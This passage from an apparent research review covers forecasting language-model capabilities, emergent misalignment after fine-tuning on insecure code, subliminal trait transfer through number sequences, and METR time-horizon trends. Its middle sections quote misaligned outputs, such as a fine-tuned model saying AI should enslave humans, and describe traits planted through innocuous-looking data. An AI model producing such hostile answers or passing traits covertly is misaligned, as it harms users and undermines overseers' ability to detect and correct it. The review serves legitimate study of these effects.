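The two networks get similar results when trained on the same dataset, but results differ widely between datasets, and the datasets' ranking changes from column to column. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest loss on general text but do much worse on the tests than the models trained on FineWeb-Edu, so choosing a model by its average loss on general text would have meant picking the wrong one for MMLU.

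This explains why the choice of validation text affected Lourie and colleagues' results so much. Each training set has its own curve, and changing the validation text shifts the curves relative to one another. It also suggests that developers can judge a new architecture or optimiser by the loss alone, since a better one moves a model along the same curve faster, but that they need to run the tests to judge a new dataset.

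The correspondence has limits. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on right answers, not accuracy, which also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. One Mamba model followed the curve on ARC Challenge without ever doing better than guessing. Most runs with plain Adam failed to converge and were excluded, so the range of optimisers was narrow, leaving AdamW with different settings. Some models lay off the curve, possibly because they used the same table of numbers for reading and writing tokens. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite Saunshi and colleagues (2024), who found a quite different relation between loss and accuracy in networks that gained layers during training. Equal loss on equal data is therefore good evidence of similar abilities for models trained in the usual ways, but may not be when the method is unusual.

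### Forecasts from compute and from other tests

OpenAI forecast a test score for GPT-4 as well as the loss. Before training finished, the company used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes more smoothly than the rate itself, and left out the hardest problems. OpenAI's most detailed published prediction, for a group of fairly easy problems, was very accurate. This was an early sign that some scores are predictable when a company controls the whole series of models and chooses a suitable measure.

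*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Krajewski and colleagues (2025) fitted accuracy directly to training compute and showed that it often follows a simple power law under controlled conditions, which makes reliable extrapolation possible. Zhang and colleagues add that noisy measures, emergent abilities and differences between training methods frequently break such trends in realistic settings.

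Few researchers can afford to train a series of models, so *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used the scores of 77 existing public models, from 21 families, on eight standard tests, including MMLU. A single weighted average of the scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such averages accounted for about 97%. Within a family, the first average rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the slope differed between families because some developers use compute more efficiently than others.

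The method works in two steps. Call the three averages S. For a model from family f trained with compute C,

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

and the score on a new, harder task is

score = σ(β · S + α)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The constants θ and ν depend on the model family. The constants β and α depend on the task but are the same for all families, so models from every family can help fit the curve for a task. To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues converted S into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to reach the same level.

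They tried this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The curves were smooth but steep. On subtraction with three-digit numbers, the fitted score rises from 3% to 89% when the equivalent compute grows tenfold. A researcher with only one model per tenfold increase in compute would see a sudden jump, and the early studies often had only about five models spread over many orders of magnitude.

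Ruan and colleagues tested the forecasts by fitting the curves to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. The table gives the typical size of the errors (root mean squared error) in percentage points, alongside the errors from a curve based only on compute.

| Task | From compute | From other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
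| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

These are real improvements, though an error of 10 points is still large. To avoid fooling themselves, Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions held up well. The team also used models no better than GPT-3.5 to predict how GPT-4 would do on two tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The errors were small, but each test had only one or two models left to check the predictions against.

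The method is less useful for predicting how a model that doesn't exist yet will perform. It forecasts one score from other scores, so the forecaster first has to predict those from the model's compute and the scores of other models in the same family. It also needs some models that already do slightly better than guessing at the new task. If developers have trained a model on the questions in the standard tests, its S will be too high, and Ruan and colleagues do not correct for that.

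### Learning to predict the rest of a run

The formulas above assume a shape for the curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network, NeuNeu, to predict the curves of language models. Its inputs are the test scores from the first part of a training run and the probabilities that the language model assigns to 256,000 pieces of ordinary text. It predicts the score at any later point in the run, with a range of likely values. They trained it on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

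Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu on runs outside its training data, including models with up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter network that is only partly a transformer. Given the first 20% of a run, NeuNeu predicted the remaining scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. S-shaped curves fitted to predict each task's score from the loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though they used the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

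Whether an error of two points is large depends on how much the scores vary. The 66 tasks appear to consist of nine tests and the 57 subjects of MMLU, so MMLU dominates the average. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from the training data gives an error of 3.9 points. The S-shaped curve does hardly better, at 3.6, and NeuNeu gets 2.0. On HellaSwag, the same three methods have errors of 6.6, 4.0 and 0.5 points, a far greater gain. But on BoolQ, NeuNeu's error is still 5.3 points. NeuNeu's ranges were about right, since the band that should have contained 80% of the true scores contained 77.6%.

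Hu and colleagues used the forecasts, made with a fifth of each run complete, to decide which of two runs would end with the better score on a task. NeuNeu's forecasts were right only 76.6% of the time and the S-shaped curve's 63.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

About 90% of the improvement over the S-shaped curve came from replacing the fixed formula with a network that takes earlier scores as input, and about 10% came from the detailed token probabilities. Adding the average probability instead didn't help. NeuNeu covers only multiple-choice tasks, and it can't make a forecast until the run has begun, so a developer may be able to use it to stop a bad run early and save most of its cost, but not to decide whether to start one.

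### When post-training changes

Researchers built almost all of these methods for models that have only been pretrained, but the models people use have also gone through later training, called post-training. Post-training can raise a score a lot without changing the pretraining loss or compute, so a curve that predicts scores from either one won't predict the increase.

Ruan and colleagues' method partly addresses this. They could use weak models to predict the gains that stronger models would make on school mathematics by writing out their reasoning, or by answering several times and taking the most common answer. But these techniques only change how people use a finished model, and Ruan and colleagues leave fine-tuning and heavier computation during answering to future work. Hu and colleagues tested their predictor only on scores during pretraining.

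Models pretrained with the same amount of compute can get very different scores after post-training, so Zhang and colleagues estimated a ceiling instead of an average. They defined the ceiling as the score that 98% of post-trained models stay below. For each of six tests, they fitted it as an S-shaped function of pretraining compute, using the scores of thousands of public models. At 10²⁴ operations of pretraining, the ceilings were 83% for following instructions, 70% for a mixed set of difficult tasks, 56% for MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 54% for advanced competition mathematics, 54% for reasoning about long stories and 42% for expert science questions.

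They then checked whether a ceiling fitted to the models of one period still held in the next, about three months later. It did for four of the six tests, where the share of new models below the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics and, to a lesser extent, following instructions, more new models than expected scored above the old ceiling. The pattern was similar in a further 2,400 models released up to March 2026, with the main exceptions again in mathematics. This is good evidence that the ceilings last for some time, but not much evidence about larger models, because Zhang and colleagues compared periods only over the range of compute that both covered. A ceiling also doesn't predict how far below it a particular model will score.

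The ceiling shifts over time on the tests where post-training improves scores most. Models already score close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro straight after pretraining, but far below it in mathematics and instruction following. Knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, so compute still predicts it fairly well. In a separate fit by model size and release date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% in mathematics between the beginning and end of their data.

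Some of the rise in mathematics scores could come from test questions that leaked into the training data. To check, Zhang and colleagues compared scores on an older mathematics test with scores on the 2025 AIME, an American competition, for models released before and after the AIME questions became public. The later models did slightly better on the AIME than expected from their other scores, but the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.15). If most of the rise is genuine, it came from new training methods whose effect nobody could have predicted from the earlier curve. Under Zhang and colleagues' approach, the ceiling must then be fitted again, which is possible only once enough models have exceeded the old one.

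## How training data shapes behaviour that tests do not cover

Models trained on the same text to the same loss usually get similar test scores, but they can behave differently on inputs that neither the training data nor the tests include. Many functions fit the same examples, and which one a model learns depends on biases in training that researchers only partly understand.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

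Suppose a single unit learns to sort objects into two classes. Every training example is either a red circle, which belongs to class A, or a blue square, which belongs to class B. The rules "red things belong to A" and "circles belong to A" both classify every training example correctly, so the loss does not favour either one. But the first rule puts a red square in A, and the second puts it in B.

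How the unit classifies a red square depends on its starting weights and on how the inputs are coded, neither of which has anything to do with the labels. Suppose red is +1 and blue is −1, circles are +1 and squares are −1, each input has its own weight, and a positive weighted sum means class A. The two inputs are equal in every training example, so each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. If both weights start at zero, they stay equal, and the unit gives a red square a .5 probability of being in class A. If the colour weight starts at 1 and the shape weight at 0, the difference stays at 1 throughout training, and the probability is .73. If both weights start at zero but the shapes are coded as +2 and −2, the shape weight grows twice as fast as the colour weight, and the unit puts the red square in class B. All three units can reach the same training loss.

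Large networks have this kind of freedom in far more directions. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the established term underspecification to mean that many parameter settings have equally low loss, and some solve the problem in qualitatively different ways. A bias towards simple functions and the starting weights both narrow the choice. In fine-tuning, these weights contain everything the model learned in pretraining.

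### Harmful answers from insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests answered with code that contained security holes. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers, ones that were harmful or hostile to people, to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. These figures come from Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a Japanese press summary of the journal article. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that when a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the model replied that AI should enslave humans.

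The 20% rate applies to eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Two control data sets help to locate the cause of the broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), so fine-tuning on code was not enough. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the misalignment largely disappeared when the requests presented the insecure code as material for a security course. This second control has the same flawed code as the original data but differs in what the request implies about the reason for writing it, so someone who looked only at the code could not have predicted the different result.

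Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theoretical model or argument that predicted the result. His team had also run a small survey that described the experiment but not its outcome, and the respondents did not expect what happened.

### Replications

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They compared each model fine-tuned on insecure code with the same model fine-tuned on secure code, to separate the effect from general damage caused by fine-tuning. In one test, models completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1's completion was "end the friendship" after fine-tuning on secure code, and a description of a confrontation with a gun after fine-tuning on insecure code.

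Only two of the 12 models showed the effect with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-70B showed it with one seed but not the other. The effect also came late in training. On average, the models had acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before the misalignment became detectable. In five of the seven affected runs, a developer could have stopped early with at least 90% of the skill and no significant misalignment. (A difference too small to be significant in a few hundred answers could still matter in a widely used model.)

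Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They found no clear relation between these behaviours and model size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the result does not rule out a threshold above 200 billion parameters.

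Their results also show how much a small test can miss. The models trained on insecure code scored an average of 0.00 for misalignment on Betley and colleagues' original eight questions, but discrimination had risen by 18% of the maximum possible increase. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on the same scale in at least one behaviour. Each combination of model and data set had only one training run, so some of these differences may come from the random seed.

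*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as considerably more brittle than earlier studies implied, and suggests that artefacts of the data sets and the evaluation may explain part of it.

### What the explanations predict

The most developed explanation is that pretraining on human writing teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious one. In the red square example, this would correspond to a weight that was already large before training began. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this explanation. The researchers identified a small set of directions in the model's internal values that were present before fine-tuning and shared across four unrelated kinds of bad data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a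 model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that the directions cause the behaviour in that model.

If pretraining supplies the bad character, changing the pretraining text might prevent the effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a test of this on four models whose pretraining data differed in what it contained about AI. These differences affected how the models behaved before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on any of three harmful data sets made all four misaligned.

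In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which questions would draw the worst answers from a fine-tuned model. The model's internal values on each question before fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in later scores. However, fitting the prediction required the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so the model had to be fine-tuned first. They also varied the learning-rate schedule to look for a solution that learned the narrow task without the broad misalignment, but did not find one. They cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues in which training reached the broad solution more easily than the narrow one.

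*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment should be treated as ordinary generalisation rather than explained in terms of character, and that researchers should study it by comparing the new data with what the base model already represents. Domingues and colleagues note that the rival accounts lead to competing predictions, but nobody can yet test them against one another because each rests on different models, data and training set-ups. Researchers have used these explanations to intervene successfully and to make partial forecasts about an effect already known to occur, but none of these studies calculates, before any fine-tuning, how much misalignment a new data set will cause.

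### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can learn a trait from training data in which even a careful reader would see nothing relevant. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers. The student also developed a preference for owls, an effect they called subliminal learning.

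Their explanation depends on the shared starting point, and a simplified version takes a few lines. Let θ₀ be the student's starting parameters and θ₀ + d the teacher's, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On an input x, the two outputs differ by about ∇f(x) · d, where ∇f(x) lists the slopes of the output in each parameter. With half the squared error as the loss, one gradient step moves the student by η(∇f(x) · d)∇f(x). The product of this step with d measures how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

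η(∇f(x) · d)²

A square is never negative, so a small step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the teacher got its trait from a small step that lowered some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss, even though the student sees none of the data used to compute it. When the student has different starting weights, the difference in outputs no longer equals ∇f(x) · d, so the product of the two is no longer a square and can have either sign.

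This fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that traits did not transfer between models that started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also treats the same starting weights as a requirement. It argues that the teacher acts much like a random network when it turns a preference into numbers, and that only a student with the same random structure can reverse the process.

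But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between models without a shared start. The study used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the share of students that assigned the target animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students in percentage points. "Different data" means the same text in another order for Pythia, and a different collection of text for OLMo.

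| Teacher and student | Pythia: share | Pythia: gain | OLMo: share | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

In Pythia, transfer is much stronger when models share starting weights. In OLMo, sharing only the data worked slightly better than sharing only the starting weights. The argument from shared starting weights therefore explains why transfer must occur in one case, but it does not justify predicting that transfer will fail in others.

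Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal lay in how often the teacher used each number. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only these frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal may take different forms in different models.

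Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation that can be used to predict which preferences a student model will pick up from its teacher. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal values in roughly one direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Adding that direction to an untrained copy of the model shows, before any student is trained, how strongly it can produce the preference. Across 16 animals, the strength of this effect correlated with later transfer (ρ = 0.752), and preferences for the four animals where the direction had no effect did not transfer.

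That is a prediction about untried cases, though only within a single set-up. Two of Blank and colleagues' broader claims did not hold in Tang and colleagues' smaller models, where traits transferred between different models and plain SGD was enough to transfer them. In those models, the strength of the teacher's preference also predicted transfer well, and adding the steering measure did not detectably improve the prediction. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's own trait may miss part of what they learned.

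### Tracing behaviour to single examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour on a given input. The simplest method follows from the training rule. One step on a training example with gradient g changes the loss on a test input with gradient h by about

−learning rate × (g · h)

We can check the formula's accuracy on the unit that scored reviews at the beginning. Its first training step, on a favourable review, had the gradient −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5. For an unfavourable test review with one positive word and four negative ones, the gradient is 0.5, 2.0 and 0.5. The dot product of the two gradients is −3.0, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the formula predicts that the step raises the loss on the test review by 0.30. The actual rise is 0.34.

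Training takes many gradient steps, and each one changes the gradients for the next. One method estimates a training example's effect at several saved copies of the model and adds up the estimates. Another method, influence functions, uses the finished model and the curvature of the loss to estimate how the best parameters would shift if one example counted slightly less. Its derivation assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which is usually not true for large networks.

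To measure the accuracy of a method that estimates how removing training data would change a model's behaviour, researchers remove some of the data, train again and compare the actual change with the estimate. This takes many runs, so it is feasible for small networks and short fine-tuning but not for pretraining a large model. The random seed complicates the comparison because it also affects behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues found that language models that differed only in their seeds gave different answers to many individual questions, and removing one example probably has a much smaller effect than changing the seed.

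Adding up the effects of single examples also fails when each effect depends on the other examples. Suppose a model learns a fact only if at least 100 examples contain it, and the training set has 150. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so the individual effects add up to zero, but if 51 are removed, the model no longer learns the fact. Similarly, if the preference in the number sequences lies in how often certain numbers appear across thousands of them, a list of the most influential sequences would not show a reader what they have in common.

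Attribution needs an input to start from, which is its most serious limit for behaviour outside the tests. Once a model has said that AI should enslave humans, researchers can look for the training examples responsible, but someone first has to ask the question that prompts this answer. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that instead compares the change in a student model's weights with directions that represent words in the base model. It identifies the acquired trait without access to the training data.

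### The argument for a theory of data and structure

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that making AI systems do what people want requires a theory of how data shape a network. Their argument starts from underspecification, the possibility that two networks with equal loss compute their answers differently. If the difference matters only in new situations, testing cannot provide assurance about those situations. What a network does there depends on the algorithms and representations it has learned.

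Developers have little direct control over the structure a network develops, because fine-tuning changes only the data or feedback it learns from. Human values involve many exceptions and subtle distinctions, so a simpler rule that gives the right answer on most training examples may be easier to learn than the intended one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that developers need to know which structures a data set will produce and how those structures behave on new inputs.

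Their most precise account of the first step comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory applies to Bayesian inference, where a learner weights every setting of the parameters by how well it fits the data, rather than following a path through them. A solution surrounded by many settings that fit nearly as well therefore gets a large total weight.

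Two loss functions illustrate how the theory measures simplicity. With the loss a² + b², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc with area πε. With the loss a², the parameter b makes no difference, so the settings form a strip of width 2√ε. If ε becomes a hundred times smaller, the disc's area shrinks by a factor of 100, but the strip's width shrinks only by a factor of 10. The exponent of ε, which is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip, is the local learning coefficient λ. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the sense that it fixes fewer of the parameters exactly.

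With n examples, and leaving out smaller terms, the learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ log n

If two solutions have the same loss, the simpler one is preferred. When data are limited, the simpler one can be preferred even if its loss is higher. For example, a solution whose λ is lower by 10 and whose loss is higher by 0.01 is preferred as long as n/log n is below 1,000, which holds up to about 9,100 examples. Beyond that, the more accurate solution is preferred. Even training data that perfectly specify the intended behaviour could therefore produce a simpler substitute for it.

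SGD is not Bayesian inference, so we need experiments to find out whether this applies to real training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a test by Carroll and colleagues (2025) with transformers that had to work out a linear relationship from examples in their input. The transformers could memorise the relationships in the training data or learn a general solution that also works for new ones. During training they first approached the general solution, which had the lower estimated λ, and later moved to memorising, which had the higher one. The theory suggests this order if more training steps act like more data. Other researchers have used λ to track how small language models develop. But estimating λ requires a trained network, and the theory does not list the possible solutions for a new data set, so nobody could have used it to predict the effect of insecure code.

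### Is such a theory necessary, or possible?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss one objection to their own position, that trial and error may be enough because machine learning has advanced this far with almost no theory of structure. They reply that engineers built early steam engines by tinkering but needed thermodynamics to run them safely at extreme pressures and temperatures. The evidence from fine-tuning supports both sides. No theory predicted emergent misalignment, but Schreiber and Goldstein found, using only saved models and a set of tests, that stopping fine-tuning early often prevents it.

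The other objection is that the subject may be too complicated to understand. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that simple tools have already found interpretable structure inside large language models, but they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be impossible to achieve.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, suggest a way to obtain guarantees without knowing what is inside a model. They treat the intended behaviour as a large population of specific requirements, train the model on some of them and test it on others drawn at random from the same population. Suppose each requirement is scored from 0 to 1 by the square of how far the model misses an acceptable level. Their simplest method then needs 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 test examples to estimate the gap in scores between new and training requirements to within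 0.1, with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds for any model, however it was trained, but it depends on the population containing the requirements that matter. Those can be hard to foresee. Before 2025, for example, few people would have thought to check how a coding data set affects a model's answers to philosophical questions.

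## Forecasting capabilities without a theory of what is learned

No theory predicts what a model will be able to do from the plan for its training run, so forecasters measure existing models and extend the trend. This does not require knowing what the models have learned, but without that knowledge forecasters cannot tell when the causes of the trend are about to change. Broad averages are much easier to forecast this way than particular abilities or dates.

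### Time horizons

Many forecasters rely on a trend published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

An ordinary test score cannot rise above 100%, so it cannot show a trend for long. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit by rating tasks according to how long they take people. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

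METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

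chance of success = σ(b × log₂(h/t))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, b sets how steeply the chance falls, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%. If h is two hours and b is 0.7, the model has a 67% chance on one-hour tasks and a 33% chance on four-hour ones. It has an 80% chance on half-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can run. It is also not enough to predict which tasks the model can do. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

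### Three growth rates from one table

METR (2026) revised its tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* and published three doubling times for the horizons of the best models, each fitted from a different start date. The last column below applies each doubling time to a horizon of 12 hours, about what METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon one year later |
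|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 43 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 209 hours |

So the same table supports forecasts of about one working week and about five. After two years, the slowest rate gives 158 hours and the fastest about 3,600, or nearly two years of full-time work. Which forecast is better depends on whether the faster growth since 2024 will last, and we cannot tell that from the measurements.

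The rates also depend on the tasks. With METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. On the new set, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend steeper. METR attributes the change to a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

Uncertainty about the human times affects the trend much less than it affects the horizons themselves. METR treats these times as exact, although some rest on a few attempts and others on estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical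 difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time.

If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, the times for those tasks would be too short and recent models' horizons too low, which could bias the slope. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether this happened.

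A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a time horizon of about six minutes, so part of the fast growth since then may come from models passing through this easier range. This cannot explain the growth from one hour to twelve.

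### A single number for general capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, takes a different approach. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The predicted score is

score = σ(a(C − D))

A computer searches for the values that bring the predictions closest to the actual scores. Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 140, another has a difficulty of 160, and both have a steepness of 0.1. Models with capabilities of 130, 140 and 150 would score 27%, 50% and 73% on the first and 5%, 12% and 27% on the second. Not every model needs a score on every benchmark. As models approach the top score on the easier benchmark, the harder one can place them on the same scale, provided enough models have scores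 on both.

Epoch set the index's units arbitrarily by assigning values to chosen models, with GPT-5 at 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has an interval scale, on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. If he is right, a straight line on the index does not prove that progress is steady, nor does a bend prove that it is speeding up. People can still check a forecast that a model will score 170, but what the forecast means depends on what models with that score turn out to do.

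Comparing index points with time horizons is one way to give them meaning. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon in the models that METR measured, so ten points would mean a horizon four times as long. Some forecasters use this relation to estimate horizons for models that METR has not tested, which adds the error of a second fitted relation to that of the first.

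### Models that outgrow the tests

Since 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, its chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR needs tasks on both sides of a 50% horizon to locate it, and its set has few that the newest models fail. The uncertainty was already large in January, when METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more had measured human completion times.

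Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two experts on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If the horizon doubles every few months, the new tasks may be too short soon after they are ready.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains on some abilities and weaker results on tasks that require judgment.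 For instance, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. METR warns that its horizons are closer to what a new hire without background knowledge could do in that time than to what an experienced employee could do. Naam argues that the gap between benchmark performance and performance on real work is far larger than people assume. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks about nine minutes long inside Google and, after correcting for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes long inside OpenAI. Horizons derived from the capabilities index were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's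 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

Horizons at different success rates can grow at different speeds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's curve to these four numbers, using three and six hours as the rough midpoints, the 50% horizon rises from a little under an hour to a little over two hours, doubling in about five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 17. The calculation is crude, since each curve rests on two points and the 80% values lie well outside them. But it shows how people can look at the same company's data and disagree about whether progress on real work is fast.

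A single curve also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for the systems that run finished models. Forecasting when agents will be able to write that code requires a separate trend for it.

### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters, sometimes even the same person, have erred in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in August 2025 that he had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year. Such progress might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was little more than two. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, ryan_greenblatt expected AI tools to speed up AI development by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR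 later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

Early in 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, called month-old forecasts "much too conservative". By May, the best model had reached the limit of what METR could measure.

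The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. In 2026, it reported that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert substantially underestimates progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, instead predicted faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred, according to its authors' later assessment.

By November 2026, judgments of *AI 2027*'s accuracy depended on what was measured. Thezvi considers the speed-up at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario overstates the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100. Both can be right, because Thezvi is comparing the pace of development and Naam what models can do unaided. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had returned to his original date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should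 they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI ever faster, seems to be coming in 2027 after all.

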